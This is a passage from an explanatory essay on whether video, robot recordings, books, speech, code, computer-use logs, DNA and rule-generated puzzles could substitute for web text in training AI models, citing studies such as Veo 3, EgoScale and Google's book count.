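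Saman Motamed and colleagues built a test called Physics-IQ in early 2025. They filmed 66 kinds of event, such as a liquid pouring or dominoes falling, and asked each model to continue the footage. Some models were given the first three seconds, while others, including OpenAI's Sora, were given only a single frame. A score of 100 meant matching the real event as closely as a second filming of the same event did. The best model scored below 30. Sora scored worst, even though its videos were the hardest to tell from real ones, so videos that looked realistic did not necessarily have realistic physics.

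These models are old by 2026 standards, and newer ones probably do better. But the survey *World Models* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion about current systems. They capture regularities, such as that objects usually fall and liquids flow, but nothing in them enforces a physical law. The survey leaves open whether watching video can ever be enough, or whether a system must also act and observe the results.

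Text prompts make it harder to interpret tests of whether video models have learned physics. As *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out, a generated apple may fall because the model has learned how things move or because the prompt specified the fall. Benchmarks also tend to reward the absence of visible mistakes. *WorldModelBench* (2025), for example, gives a video one point for each of five physical laws it doesn't break, so a video in which nothing happens could score well.

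### Veo 3 and tasks nobody trained it for

The best evidence that video models can become general comes from Google DeepMind. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave the company's Veo 3 model a starting picture and a written instruction, and treated the eight-second video it generated as its answer. To test edge detection, for example, they asked it to turn all the edges in a photograph into black outlines and fade out the rest. They collected 18,384 videos across 62 tasks that they judged by eye and 7 that they scored quantitatively.

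| Task | Veo 2 | Veo 3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding edges (score from 0 to 1) | not given here | 0.77 | 0.90 for a specialist system |
| Separating objects (overlap with the correct outline) | not given here | 0.74 | 0.73 for Google's image editor |
| Lining up the right number of animals | about chance | 93% | 100% expected of a perfect model |
| Solving a 5-by-5 maze | 14% | 78% | |

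Nobody had trained Veo 3 for these tasks. It was also much better than Veo 2, which Google had announced about six months earlier. The researchers compare Veo 3 with GPT-3, which was also often worse than specialist systems, and think a "GPT-3 moment for vision" is conceivable.

The scores in the table are the best of ten attempts. If each attempt at a maze had a 14% chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one success 78% of the time, so the model may fail most individual attempts. Results also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. On a task of completing a symmetrical pattern, scores for the best and worst prompts differed by 40 percentage points for familiar shapes and 64 for random ones. Veo 3 did worse than chance on visual puzzles that required rotating or reflecting an object, and it failed to plan how to move a sofa through a small door.

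Text also played a large part. Google's software passes each prompt through a language model before it reaches the video model, and Wiedemer and colleagues think the language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that accepts images, couldn't reliably solve the mazes from the picture alone, so Veo 3 seems to contribute something there. But Gemini did better than Veo 3 on small mazes written out in typed characters.

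Veo 3 is general in a narrower sense than GPT-3. Its visual tasks range from removing blur to rolling a burrito, but every answer has to be a video. It can follow an instruction such as "all animals line up in a row" only because its developers trained it on video together with words.

### Text and video together

Most developers have paired images and video with text. LeCun thinks it is too early to do this and calls it cheating, because language becomes a crutch for vision systems that haven't learned to see properly. But he also reports that the same image network learns much better features from labels and written descriptions than from reconstructing damaged images, which suggests that text supplies something the pixels don't.

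It is hard to tell what video adds to a system that began as a language model, because that model has already learned so much. Tong and colleagues therefore trained models from scratch. Their standard model used 1.5 billion weights for each token, and learned text by next-token prediction and pictures by a form of diffusion. In the main comparison, they trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text, and others on the same text plus 520 billion tokens of video, captioned images or a mixture.

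Adding video without captions slightly improved the model's predictions of ordinary web text. On a separate collection of notes, all the mixed models did slightly worse than the one trained on text alone. Captioned images harmed text prediction most, which Tong and colleagues attribute to the odd style of captions, not to the images. Many researchers had assumed that pictures and words compete for space in a network. In the blog post *The Future of Multimodal Does not Involve Text*, a researcher complains that adding vision to language models has often made their reasoning in text worse. The results from Tong's team suggest that this is avoidable.

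Adding text to a fixed amount of image data consistently improved the images the models generated, but adding images or video left text prediction nearly unchanged. If hundreds of billions of video tokens held much of what people write about, a model that learned from them should have predicted text noticeably better. But with only 1.5 billion weights in use, these models may have been too small to benefit.

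Uncaptioned video was more useful for predicting what a robot would see as it moved. A model trained on 50 billion tokens of navigation data and 50 billion of general video predicted better routes than one trained on 100 billion tokens of navigation data alone. When training used 200 billion tokens in total, performance levelled off once navigation data made up 1% of them. General video had therefore taught the model a good deal about how scenes change as a camera moves, and the model needed little navigation data to connect this to commands.

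The default models still depended partly on earlier language training, because their input came from SigLIP 2, a fixed network that had learned from images with text. Models that worked from raw pixels instead generated clearly worse pictures, although they answered questions about images almost as well. This fits LeCun's argument for predicting abstract features, but text had helped determine the features used here.

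Tong and colleagues also measured how best to divide a computing budget between model size and training data, as Hoffmann and colleagues had done for text. For a budget of $C$ FLOPs, the best number of tokens grew as $C^{0.53}$ for text and $C^{0.63}$ for images. The best ratio of visual to text data therefore rises with model size. It is 14 times higher at 100 billion weights than at 1 billion, and 51 times higher at a trillion. At a trillion weights, the visual data alone would take more compute than developers now spend on pretraining language models. A mixture of experts, which uses only some of the network's weights for each token, halved the gap between the two exponents.

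### A substitute for text, or only a later source

Some researchers think video had to wait for better methods and more compute, and the record partly supports them. In 2018, nobody had a good way to generate varied video or to learn useful features from it without labels, and LeCun's team spent about ten years on approaches that he calls a complete failure. A video model on the scale of GPT-3 could have been trained on only 37 years of footage, at a frame rate too low to show most movement. Since then, the methods have improved quickly, and Tong and colleagues describe unlabelled video as largely untapped. The blog post predicts that text will "take a back seat" in the most powerful systems within 5 to 10 years.

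More compute would not add information that the video lacks, though. A million hours of street scenes contain a great deal about how people walk and very little about contract law, and the parts of video that do deal with contract law are mostly people talking. V-JEPA 2 trained on a million hours of video, which would come to about 900 billion tokens at Tong and colleagues' rate, three times GPT-3's training text. It learned to recognise and anticipate physical events. The comparison isn't quite fair to video, because V-JEPA 2 had about 1 billion weights and GPT-3 had 175 billion. But V-JEPA 2 gained the abilities one would expect from its data, and a larger model would probably gain more of the same kind.

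LeCun could reply that this is the wrong standard. He rates a cat's understanding of the physical world above any language model's, though a cat has never read anything. If broad competence meant getting around a house, catching prey and avoiding danger, video and experience would be more natural sources than text. But video could not replace text in 2020 for the abilities language models showed first, such as translating, summarising and answering questions, and there is little sign that it would have become able to without the words that came with it. It is still unknown whether a much larger model could work out arithmetic or other people's motives from silent film, because nobody has trained one.

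## Robot data

A robot that folds a towel can record how far each joint turned along with its camera footage, so its recordings include the actions that most video lacks. Very few such recordings exist, and developers have dealt with the shortage mainly by starting from models trained on text and images.

### What a recording contains

Suppose a person steers a one-armed robot to put a sponge in a sink. Many times a second, a computer saves the images from the robot's cameras, the positions of its joints and the command that the person gave it. Grover, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Generalization in Vision–Language–Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations*, write each command as seven numbers:

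$$a_t = (\Delta x, \Delta y, \Delta z, \phi, \theta, \psi, g)$$

A command for one robot arm is seven numbers. The first three are how far the gripper should move in each direction, the next three are how it should turn, and the last, $g$, is whether it should be open or closed. A robot with two arms needs 14 numbers. One written instruction, such as "put the sponge in the sink", covers the whole recording. In training, a network sees the images, the joint positions and the instruction, and has to predict the commands given by the person controlling the robot.

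Most of this data comes from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot by remote control. Each hour of data takes an hour of a skilled operator's time on a working robot, and nobody can speed up the process. OpenAI Five could collect 250 years of Dota a day because the game is software. Factories have thousands of robots that work around the clock, but their owners save little of the data, and most of the robots repeat the same few movements, such as welds on a car body.

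Simulators work well for robots that walk or fly but badly for robots that handle objects. When a gripper touches a glass, the result depends on friction and tiny changes of shape that are hard to measure, and an error of less than a millimetre can determine whether the glass falls.

Recordings from one robot may also be of little use to another. A command to turn the fourth joint by two degrees has a different effect on an arm with longer segments, and no effect on one with three joints. Researchers have pooled data anyway in Open X-Embodiment, a shared collection of over a million recordings from more than twenty kinds of robot. But *CLAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that early models trained to fit all the command formats at once did poorly. Text doesn't have this problem, because a sentence is the same whatever keyboard its author used.

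### Goldberg's 100,000 years

In the journal editorial *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest reported dataset from teleoperated robots contained about one year of data, which many robots and operators had collected in slightly less than a year. At that rate, he wrote, a general-purpose robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT would arrive in 100,000 years. He used the figure to argue that robots need a much faster source of data, not to forecast when such a robot would arrive.

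Goldberg doesn't show the conversion, but the size of the text portion is easy to check. Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens are about 11.5 trillion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 88,000 years to finish, not counting images.

Robot data collection has advanced considerably since then. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) assembled about 47,000 hours of experience from four kinds of source for SWAM, a robot model they released with its data.

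| Source | Hours | Years of continuous recording | Includes commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| General video | 10,910 | 1.2 | No |
| First-person video | 10,986 | 1.3 | No |
| People using handheld grippers | 15,285 | 1.7 | Yes, for the gripper |
| Robots | 9,836 | 1.1 | Yes |
| Total | 47,017 | 5.4 | |

Goldberg's 100,000 years is about 19,000 times the total. But he counts only data that combines video with a robot's motion commands, and only the last source strictly meets that definition. The 100,000 years is about 89,000 times as long as that source alone. If data from the handheld grippers counts too, the ratio is about 35,000.

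These ratios compare hours of reading with hours of robot operation, but an hour of each contains different kinds and amounts of data. A person reads about 20,000 tokens in an hour, while a robot that records 30 frames a second saves 108,000 sets of images and commands, most of them nearly identical to the one before. If we compare tokens with the numbers that make up the robot's commands, the ratio is about 2,200 to 1. SWAM's robot recordings have about 1.06 billion frames with 14 of these numbers each, or about 15 billion in total, while the larger DeepSeek-V4 model trained on 33 trillion tokens.

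The roboticist Sergey Levine gave a much smaller estimate of the gap, telling Patel in 2025 that the robot data at his company, Physical Intelligence, was 10 to 100 times smaller than the datasets used to train models on text and images together. He also warned that robot data takes up an enormous number of bytes but probably contains little information per byte. Estimates of the gap therefore run from 10-fold to 100,000-fold depending on the unit, and no unit yet measures how much a network can learn from the data. Even by the smallest estimate, robot data falls well short, and it lacks variety as well as hours.

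### How a language model becomes a robot controller

A year of data is too little for a robot to learn all three of what a sponge is, what "tidy up" means and how to move its arm, so developers get the first two from other data. They begin with a language model, attach a network that turns images into a form the language model can process, and train the pair on images with text. The result is a vision-language model, which can answer questions about a photograph. They then add a component that outputs commands for the robot and train the whole system on robot recordings, which makes it a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Physical Intelligence built π0 this way on Gemma, a language model that Google lets anyone download.

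A language model can produce robot commands by treating them as words. OpenVLA, an open model, reassigns rarely used tokens so that each stands for a small range of movement. Grover and colleagues instead have the model write a movement such as 0.0312 as a string of digits, which lets it use what it already learned about numbers.

The other way is to add a second network, often called an action expert, which produces a short sequence of commands at once. It usually learns by flow matching, a close relative of the diffusion method behind video generators. Training mixes the true commands $a$ with random noise $\epsilon$ in proportions set by $\tau$, a number between 0 and 1, and the network $v$ has to predict the difference between them:

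$$a_\tau = (1-\tau)\,a + \tau\,\epsilon, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert v(a_\tau) - (\epsilon - a) \rVert^2$$

Suppose the true movement is 2 centimetres, the noise is 10 and $\tau$ is one half. The network receives 6, an equal mix of the two, and should output 8, the noise minus the movement. Subtracting half of 8 from 6 recovers the 2. The network also receives the images and the instruction, which it needs to infer the true movement from the noisy value. When the robot acts, the network starts from pure noise, as a video generator does.

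Levine says the main benefit of the pretrained part is prior knowledge about the world. If someone tells the robot to clean up the kitchen, the model can first write out that it should pick up the dish and then the sponge, and the action expert only has to carry out each step. SWAM also starts from a pretrained model, but its model is a video generator that had already learned to connect written descriptions with video. SWAM then learns to predict video and commands together.

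### What robot training damages

Training a model on robot data changes the weights that store what it learned from internet data. Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *TwinBrainVLA*, using Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model with 4 billion weights. After training on robot recordings alone, its score on POPE, a test that asks whether particular objects are in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Guessing yes or no would score about 50%, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers.

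Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026), in *Bring Back Language to Actions*, found similar losses in two of Physical Intelligence's models, π0-FAST and π0.5. PaliGemma, the vision-language model behind both, correctly answered 53.8% of the questions on VQAv2, which tests understanding of photographs. The robot versions correctly answered 9.9% and 8.2%.

They then tried to undo the damage without retraining either model. They subtracted PaliGemma's weights from the robot model's, split the difference into many components, and learned how much of each component to keep. The merged version of π0.5 answered 48.7% of the questions, and its success rate on three sets of simulated robot tasks stayed within 3 percentage points of the original's. Mixing all the weights in the same proportion worked much worse. Even a blend that was nine tenths π0-FAST succeeded on only 5% to 17% of the tasks.

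So one set of weights can control a robot arm and still interpret photographs. The experiment doesn't show that the damaged models still contained the old knowledge, because merging required a copy of PaliGemma, which could have supplied it.

A robot model that loses most of its ability to answer questions about photographs can still perform familiar tasks, but it does worse when something changes. π0.5 succeeded on 88% to 96% of the simulated tasks, which were familiar, after losing most of that ability. Grover and colleagues tested OpenVLA in simulation on picking up a can. It succeeded 36.7% of the time with the instruction it was trained on and 12.1% when they reworded it, for example as "grasp the can". They then trained a version that kept an unchanged copy of the image network, wrote its commands as digits, and spent half of each training batch on images with text. That version succeeded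 90.3% of the time with the original wording and 84.5% with the new wording. It was not trained on reworded instructions either, so its understanding of them came from the pretrained model.

Robot recordings also contain little language to learn from, since a single instruction may cover thousands of images and commands. In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model trained the usual way was following its instructions or only reacting to the picture. When they paired an instruction such as "move upward" with a picture from a recording of the opposite movement, the model moved in the instructed direction 35% of the time, compared with 98% when the picture matched. Choosing at random would have scored 50%, so the model was following the picture more than the instruction.

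Researchers disagree about whether mixing ordinary images and text into robot training prevents the damage. Yu and colleagues mixed the two in equal parts and still saw a steep decline, and π0.5 was also damaged despite such training. But *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) reports that a model trained on its mixture scored only slightly below the original on most general tests, while robot data alone caused severe forgetting. The teams used different models and data, so the details of the mixture probably matter.

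*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) found that when a trained robot model learned further tasks, a skill that seemed lost often came back after very little retraining. In response, *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) reported that models that forget almost nothing in familiar scenes can still forget heavily in unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar scenes matter more for a household robot because kitchens differ from home to home.

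Yu and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping two copies of the vision-language model. One stays frozen, while the other learns to control the robot and can draw on the frozen copy. On four simulated tasks with a model of 3 billion weights, this raised average success from 52.5% to 58.4%. A single copy with 7 billion weights reached only 44.8%, so the gain didn't come from size alone.

### Learning from human hands

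People also move objects with their hands, and a camera worn on the head records roughly what a robot's camera would see. If software can work out the hand movements from the video, ordinary chores can provide training data without a robot or someone to operate it.

*Scalable Vision-Language-Action Model Pretraining for Robotic Manipulation with Real-Life Human Activity Videos* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that turns unscripted film of people into training examples for robots. The program reconstructs the path of each hand in three dimensions and cuts the film wherever the wrist slows down, which usually marks the change from one action to the next. A language model that accepts images then writes an instruction for each clip. This produced a million short examples with 26 million frames, or about 240 hours at 30 frames a second. A model trained first on these examples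 and then on a small amount of robot data succeeded more often and handled new objects better.

NVIDIA's EgoScale (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea at a much larger scale, training a VLA on 20,854 hours of first-person video covering 6,015 tasks. Earlier collections were far smaller, with 829 hours in EgoDex and 1,362 in EgoVerse, according to *Not All Actions Are Equal* (2026). Zheng and colleagues converted the positions of 21 points on each human hand into settings for the 22 joints of a robot hand. To link human and robot movements, they added about 50 hours of data from people and 4 hours from robots doing similar tasks in matching scenes. They then trained the model on up to 100 demonstrations of each final task.

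The five tasks included sorting playing cards and moving liquid with a syringe. Pretraining on human video and then on the matched recordings raised average success by 54% over a model that skipped both. When the team varied the amount of human video and left out the matched recordings, the average task completion score rose from 0.30 at 1,000 hours to 0.71 at 20,000, or about 0.09 per doubling. The error in predicting hand movements also fell by a nearly constant amount with each doubling, and lower error went with better performance on the real robot. A developer could therefore estimate the value of more video before paying for it, as Kaplan and colleagues' curves had made possible for text.

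The evidence is thinner than for text. The curve has five points, each model had about ten attempts at a task, and a score that can't exceed 1 has to flatten eventually. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, also raises the question of how much the result depends on a robot hand that closely resembles a human one. Zheng and colleagues found gains of more than 30 percentage points on a robot with three-fingered hands, but a suction cup or flat pincers are much less like a human hand.

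Goldberg is more doubtful about video that wasn't made to train robots. He estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, which is probably too low, because people upload nearly that much each year at the rate Villalobos and colleagues used. His main objection is that software can't recover movements precisely enough from ordinary two-dimensional video. EgoScale argues that imprecise movements are good enough for pretraining if the model is then trained on a little precise data.

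A third method is to have people do chores with a handheld gripper like the robot's, fitted with a camera and sensors, so that the movements need much less conversion. This was SWAM's largest data source, and Zhou and colleagues found that it improved control in simulation and on real robots. With unfamiliar objects and backgrounds, SWAM succeeded in 40% of attempts at three real tasks, compared with 23% for the best competing model. That is a large improvement, but SWAM still failed most of the time in new settings, and its abilities were far narrower than those of language models in 2020.

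### Robots at work and cars on the road

A robot that does paid work produces data as a by-product, much as people produced web pages while pursuing other aims. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, has machines that sort parcels and signal for human help when they drop one. In four years the machines sorted over 100 million parcels and together recorded 22 years of data, all of it on parcel sorting. That is about 20 times as much as all the robot recordings in SWAM.

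Cars show the same pattern at a larger scale. A car can log its camera images together with the steering, accelerator and brake on journeys it is making anyway. A fleet of 1,000 cars that drove ten hours a day would record 3.65 million hours in a year, about 370 times SWAM's robot data. These logs contain a lot of information about roads, weather and how pedestrians behave, but none about how to hold a cup. Goldberg chose driving as a good place to start because the task and the surroundings vary little.

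Working robots have so far added skills close to the ones they started with. Waymo, which runs robot taxis in several US cities, has progressed to merging on highways, and Ambi has gone from sorting parcels to stacking them. Driving is still difficult despite plentiful data. Google started its self-driving project in 2009, and Waymo still relies on remote operators when a car meets something unfamiliar. Goldberg has heard that Waymo combines learned networks with older, hand-built engineering, as Ambi does, and he recommends the same combination for putting other robots to useful work soon.

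### Can robotics follow the same path as language models?

Levine expects the data robots collect at work to close the gap. Once a robot is useful enough for people to want it, its work will produce data that improves it, and the improved robot will get more work. He calls this a flywheel, and in 2025 he hoped to see it start within a year or two. His median estimate for a robot that could run a household on its own was five years. He doesn't know how much data that will take, and thinks it is more useful to ask how much is needed to get started.

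Patel objected that millions of people use language models, yet no obvious flywheel has made the models good at every job. Levine replied that one was close to working, with people still in the loop, and that robots have some advantages. People can easily see that a T-shirt is badly folded, but they may never notice a chatbot's wrong answer. The robot can also fold the shirt again and learn from the correction, while a car can't undo a collision. People can also teach robots by talking to them. Once π0.5 was good enough, Levine's team improved it by standing next to the robot and telling it which object to pick up next.

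Patel also doubted that robots would surprise their makers as language models do, since people collect robot data deliberately, one task at a time. Levine replied with an anecdote about a laundry-folding robot that accidentally picked up two shirts and threw the second back in the bin, which nobody had taught it to do. The anecdote is encouraging, but it comes from a founder with a company to promote, and putting back a spare shirt is a small step compared with writing a recipe in a phonetic alphabet.

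Eric Jang, a robotics researcher, predicts in *Smooth Exponentials for Robotics* (2026) that robots will improve as steadily as language models have, perhaps making the same progress in only 12 to 24 months. He used to believe that household robots would need millions of hours of teleoperated data from customers' homes. He changed his mind after results such as EgoScale, which suggest that a robot can learn general skills from one kind of data and needs only a little data from its own body. He roughly estimates that developers in 2026 train on millions of hours of first-person video, hundreds of thousands of hours from handheld grippers, tens of thousands from teleoperated robots, and a few hours from the exact robot in a demonstration.

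A million hours is only 114 years, so Goldberg's figure is still almost 900 times larger. But if Jang is right that a few hours of data from the target robot are enough, the total amount of robot data matters much less than Goldberg's ratio implies. Jang also expects steady progress because many teams are now trying different approaches, so the failure of any one hardly matters, and because general language models such as GPT-6 Astra have begun to do some robot tasks without special training.

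If that last observation holds up in wider tests, robotics will gain from every improvement in models pretrained on text. Progress may still be uneven because real robots are slow to test. Developers could measure a language model's progress on thousands of written questions overnight, but someone has to reset the table after each attempt by a real robot. Jang hopes that measuring a model's accuracy at predicting commands in held-out recordings can replace many of those trials, and EgoScale's results offer some support, though on only five tasks.

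He expects the first two or three general-purpose home robots to go on sale in October 2027, to only a few thousand enthusiasts, and to do only simple jobs such as tidying objects away and folding laundry. Those homes would be the first real test of Levine's flywheel, because the robots would encounter a variety of rooms and belongings not found in any parcel depot.

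## Other possible sources, from libraries to artificial data

Games, video and robot recordings leave out most of what people write about. The remaining candidates are closer to text. Printed books, recorded speech and private messages are human language stored outside the open web. Computer code is also writing, in languages that people designed for machines. Records of people using computers combine language and actions. DNA sequences are the only remaining candidate that people did not create.

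### Every book ever printed

Google planned to scan every book in the world, so it needed to know how many there were. *Books of the world, stand up and be counted!* (Taycher, 2010) describes how the company started with nearly a billion catalogue records, merged the duplicates, and removed maps, audio recordings and other items that were not books, which left 129,864,880 books.

Weinberger (2010) assumed the precision of Google's total was not meant seriously, since any such total depends on an arbitrary definition of a book. Google counted every edition of *Hamlet* separately, and a hardcover and a paperback of the same text as two books. The number of different texts is therefore well below 130 million, though publishers have added more since 2010. The total also excludes about 16 million bound volumes of periodicals and government documents.

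For the average length, the best-documented collection is Harvard Library's. Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025), in *Institutional Books 1.0*, processed Google's scans of it and counted 249,001 tokens per volume with the tokenizer of Llama 3.1. Multiplying the two figures gives

$$129{,}864{,}880 \times 249{,}001 \approx 32\times10^{12}\ \text{tokens}$$

Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so every book ever printed would have filled its training set about twice.

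Harvard's average may be too high for books in general. Most of the volumes date from 1820 to 1920, they cover more than 250 languages, and tokenizers often split old spellings, scanning errors and less common languages into more tokens. Books in two other collections are shorter on average. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021) reports that DeepMind's collection had 3.42 trillion tokens from 20.5 million English books, or about 167,000 each. The data in Google's *Find out what's in a word, or five* (2010) came to 500 billion words from 5.2 million books, or about 120,000 tokens each.

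| Average length taken from | Tokens per book | All books (trillions of tokens) | Multiple of Llama 3's training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard's volumes | 249,000 | 32 | 2.2 |
| DeepMind's English books | 167,000 | 22 | 1.4 |
| Google's word counts | 120,000 | 16 | 1.0 |

If repeated editions make up half the total, the two lower estimates fall below Llama 3's training text. Even the highest estimate is slightly less than the 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for its larger V4 model.

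Harvard's public-domain books could nearly have supplied enough text to train GPT-3. The 983,004 volumes contain 242 billion tokens, and GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion, or about 1.2 million books at the average length of Harvard's.

Books also have good content, since authors and editors put more work into them than most people put into a forum post. But they contain few of the question-and-answer exchanges and labelled summaries from which GPT-2 learned to do tasks. Textbooks, the most instructive kind, are scarce. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) roughly estimates that all English textbooks together contain at most 16 billion words, or about 20 billion tokens, which is a fifteenth of GPT-3's training text.

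### Scanning and permission

Printed books must be scanned before a network can train on them. *BEA 2011* (2011), a blog post, reports a talk in which James Crawford, Google's engineering director for books, said the company had scanned more than 15 million books, containing 2 trillion words. Libraries wanted their books back intact, so Google held each one in a cradle and used software to flatten the curve of the pages in the scans. After fifteen years, Google had scanned more than 40 million books. At that pace, scanning the world's 130 million books would take nearly half a century.

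Scanning is faster when the books are cut up. Anthropic started Project Panama in early 2024 because its executives wanted books that could teach Claude "how to write well", according to documents described by Euronews (2026). The company bought second-hand books, tens of thousands at a time, and a contractor sliced off the spines with a hydraulic machine. Within about a year it had spent tens of millions of dollars on millions of books, according to a Washington Post investigation quoted in *Inside an AI Start-Up’s Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions* (Price, 2026). Literary Hub reports that Anthropic asked for 500,000 to two million books in six months.

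Even at the low end of that range, scanning GPT-3's 1.2 million books would take little more than a year. Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens would require about 60 million books, which would take 15 years to scan at the top rate. If each book costs $10 to buy and scan, a guess that fits the rounded figures, the total would be around $600 million. Money might not be enough, because many of those titles survive only in libraries that won't let anyone cut them up for scanning.

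Scanning a book doesn't give anyone permission to use it. Crawford called rights the biggest problem. About three million books were in the public domain, and most of the rest were out of print but still under copyright. Years later, Fortune (2017) quoted the writer James Somers on a Google database of 25 million books that nobody is allowed to read, though the magazine noted that anyone could search them.

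Google-owned DeepMind drew only a quarter of its training text from books and more than half from the web, although books made up about two thirds of the tokens in its 2021 collection. This suggests that a developer with millions of books still wanted web pages, though it isn't experimental evidence.

### Speech, private messages and code

Speech is the most abundant form of language. If eight billion people each spoke 10,000 words a day, they would produce about 100 trillion tokens daily, a third of Epoch AI's central estimate of usable public text. Very little of it is recorded, and most people would object to being recorded. Conversation also leaves out what both speakers can see, so a model would learn less from a transcript of "put it over there" than from a written instruction.

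Recorded speech is easier to get, but there is much less of it. According to a New York Times report that gentic.news relays, OpenAI built its speech recogniser, Whisper, to transcribe more than a million hours of YouTube. At 150 words a minute, a million hours comes to only about 11 billion tokens, or 4% of GPT-3's training text.

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook hold about 1,000 trillion tokens of private text, and that messaging apps hold about as many. They calculate that using all of it would postpone a shortage of training text by only about a year and a half, because datasets have been growing so fast. They don't expect companies to use it, because training on people's messages would seriously violate their privacy, the writing is probably worse than web text, and ownership is split among rival companies.

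People write computer code in a strict notation. A variable defined on line 10 may determine what has to appear on line 400, so predicting code well requires tracking information over long distances. Code can also partly make up for missing text. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments in which repeating text and adding code compensated for cuts of up to 75% in the text budget.

Code is limited in subject matter. Its comments and variable names refer to customers, invoices and weather but explain little about them. Much of the code that AI developers train models on also comes from the web, where programmers post it for others to use and improve. Without the web, most of that code would have stayed on company computers.

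### Records of work, and DNA

A finished report rarely records how its author made it. A log of the author's screen, clicks and keystrokes would show the spreadsheet she checked, the figure she corrected and the colleague she asked. In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue calls such unpublished knowledge the "dark matter of the internet" and says AI systems do worst where web coverage is thin.

Logs of computer use could supply a lot of data. If a million office workers each performed an action every two seconds for 1,800 hours a year, they would produce about 3 trillion actions annually. But few employers have kept such logs, which would also contain passwords and customers' details. An action means little without the words on the screen, so a network that couldn't read would learn mostly where people click. Usage logs are therefore better as a second stage of training, after text, than as a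 first. Minecraft recordings had a similar limitation, since they taught an agent to craft tables but nothing outside the game.

Developers now pay for data that the web doesn't provide. According to willdepue, they spend about $7 billion a year with outside suppliers, and he expects total spending on data to pass $100 billion a year by 2030. He is arguing for a huge data-collection effort, so the forecast is partly advocacy.

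DNA is a good test of whether a large quantity of data and next-token prediction are enough to produce general capability, because a genome is already a string of letters. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2015 forecast that laboratories would produce 2 to 40 million terabytes of genomic data a year by 2025. The 510 trillion tokens of text on the searchable web take up about 2,000 terabytes, so even the low forecast for one year is about a thousand times larger.

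Most of those letters are redundant. Two people's genomes agree at roughly 999 positions in 1,000, and sequencing machines read the same stretch many times to catch errors. The rest can teach a network which proteins work and how species are related. Evolution produced these patterns without human help, so DNA is an independent source. But a network won't learn to translate French or write a complaint by predicting the next letter of a genome, however well it does so.

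### Would language models have appeared without the web?

In willdepue's view, there would have been "comparably minimal progress" in AI if computers, chips and the transformer had all developed as they did but nobody had published text on open web pages. He calls the internet a "one-time civilizational subsidy", decades of unplanned accumulation that happened to make a perfect dataset. Kevin Lu makes a similar argument in his essay on the internet as the only important technology.

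The library figures suggest that this is too pessimistic about the first broadly competent models. By 2011, Google's scans already contained about 2.5 trillion tokens, more than eight times what GPT-3 trained on. The three million public-domain books would have come to about 500 billion tokens if they were of average length for the collection. Someone without access to Google's scans could have bought and cut up enough books for roughly the cost of Project Panama. Commissioning new text would have cost much more. At the typing speed that Villalobos and colleagues assume, GPT-3's training text would have taken about 34,000 people a year to type, probably at a cost of around a billion dollars, with no time allowed for thinking about what to write.

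A model trained only on library books would have been narrower. If its developers had used only public-domain books, most of its knowledge would have been a century old, with nothing about computers. Even with modern books, its training data would have included little casual writing and few worked answers to strangers' questions. A library has no close equivalent of StackExchange, whose pages were so influential in Ruis and colleagues' study of reasoning.

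Without the web, general AI capability would probably have come later, because free text let OpenAI try out its ideas at almost no cost. GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of training text correspond to about 40,000 books. A laboratory could have afforded to scan that many, but would have done so only if it suspected that the result would be worth having. Each success with free text made the next, larger run easier to justify. Without the web, the owners of large archives, such as Google, would have had a big head start.

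The willdepue argument is stronger for later progress. All the world's books would make up roughly one or two training sets the size of Llama 3's, and nobody could have obtained them all. Without internet text, developers would have had to turn sooner to private text, reinforcement learning or artificial data. Silver and Sutton might welcome that, but no agent has yet become broadly competent from experience alone. Although nobody can test this, it seems most likely that language models would have arrived some years later, and that fewer developers would have built them and run short of text much sooner.

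### Data generated by rules

Another way around a shortage is to generate training data with a simple program. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained models on a few million tokens of short generated puzzles, such as sorting a list of symbols or merging two lists and removing duplicates, before moving on to ordinary data.

After training on 2.1 million puzzle tokens, a model needed only 55% of the usual amount of web text to reach the same loss. The figure was 67% for computer code after the same number of puzzle tokens, and 86% for mathematics after 10.4 million. In smaller tests, shuffling the symbols in each puzzle removed the benefit, so their order must have mattered. Models with up to 1.3 billion weights also improved.

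The puzzles probably help because they give a network practice in skills that text also requires, such as remembering what has already appeared. But a sorting program is only a few lines long, so a network can learn little from it. Jiang and colleagues found that more puzzle data wasn't always better, and they present the puzzles as a warm-up before training on real text.

Later that year Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, asked whether such a warm-up is worth the computation. They tested three kinds of rule-generated data: strings of matched brackets, grids of cells that change by a fixed rule, and a made-up language in which the model has to look up values that appeared earlier. In some tests they also tried ordinary computer code. In each comparison, one model trained only on natural text, while the others had the same training budget but used a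 small part of it for the warm-up.

| Condition | Set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce text | 100 million tokens, repeated as often as the budget allowed; up to 10% of compute on the warm-up | Any warm-up made the loss on text worse |
| Plentiful text | Three budgets, with the best model size found for each; 1% or 5% on the warm-up | No warm-up was significantly better than text alone |
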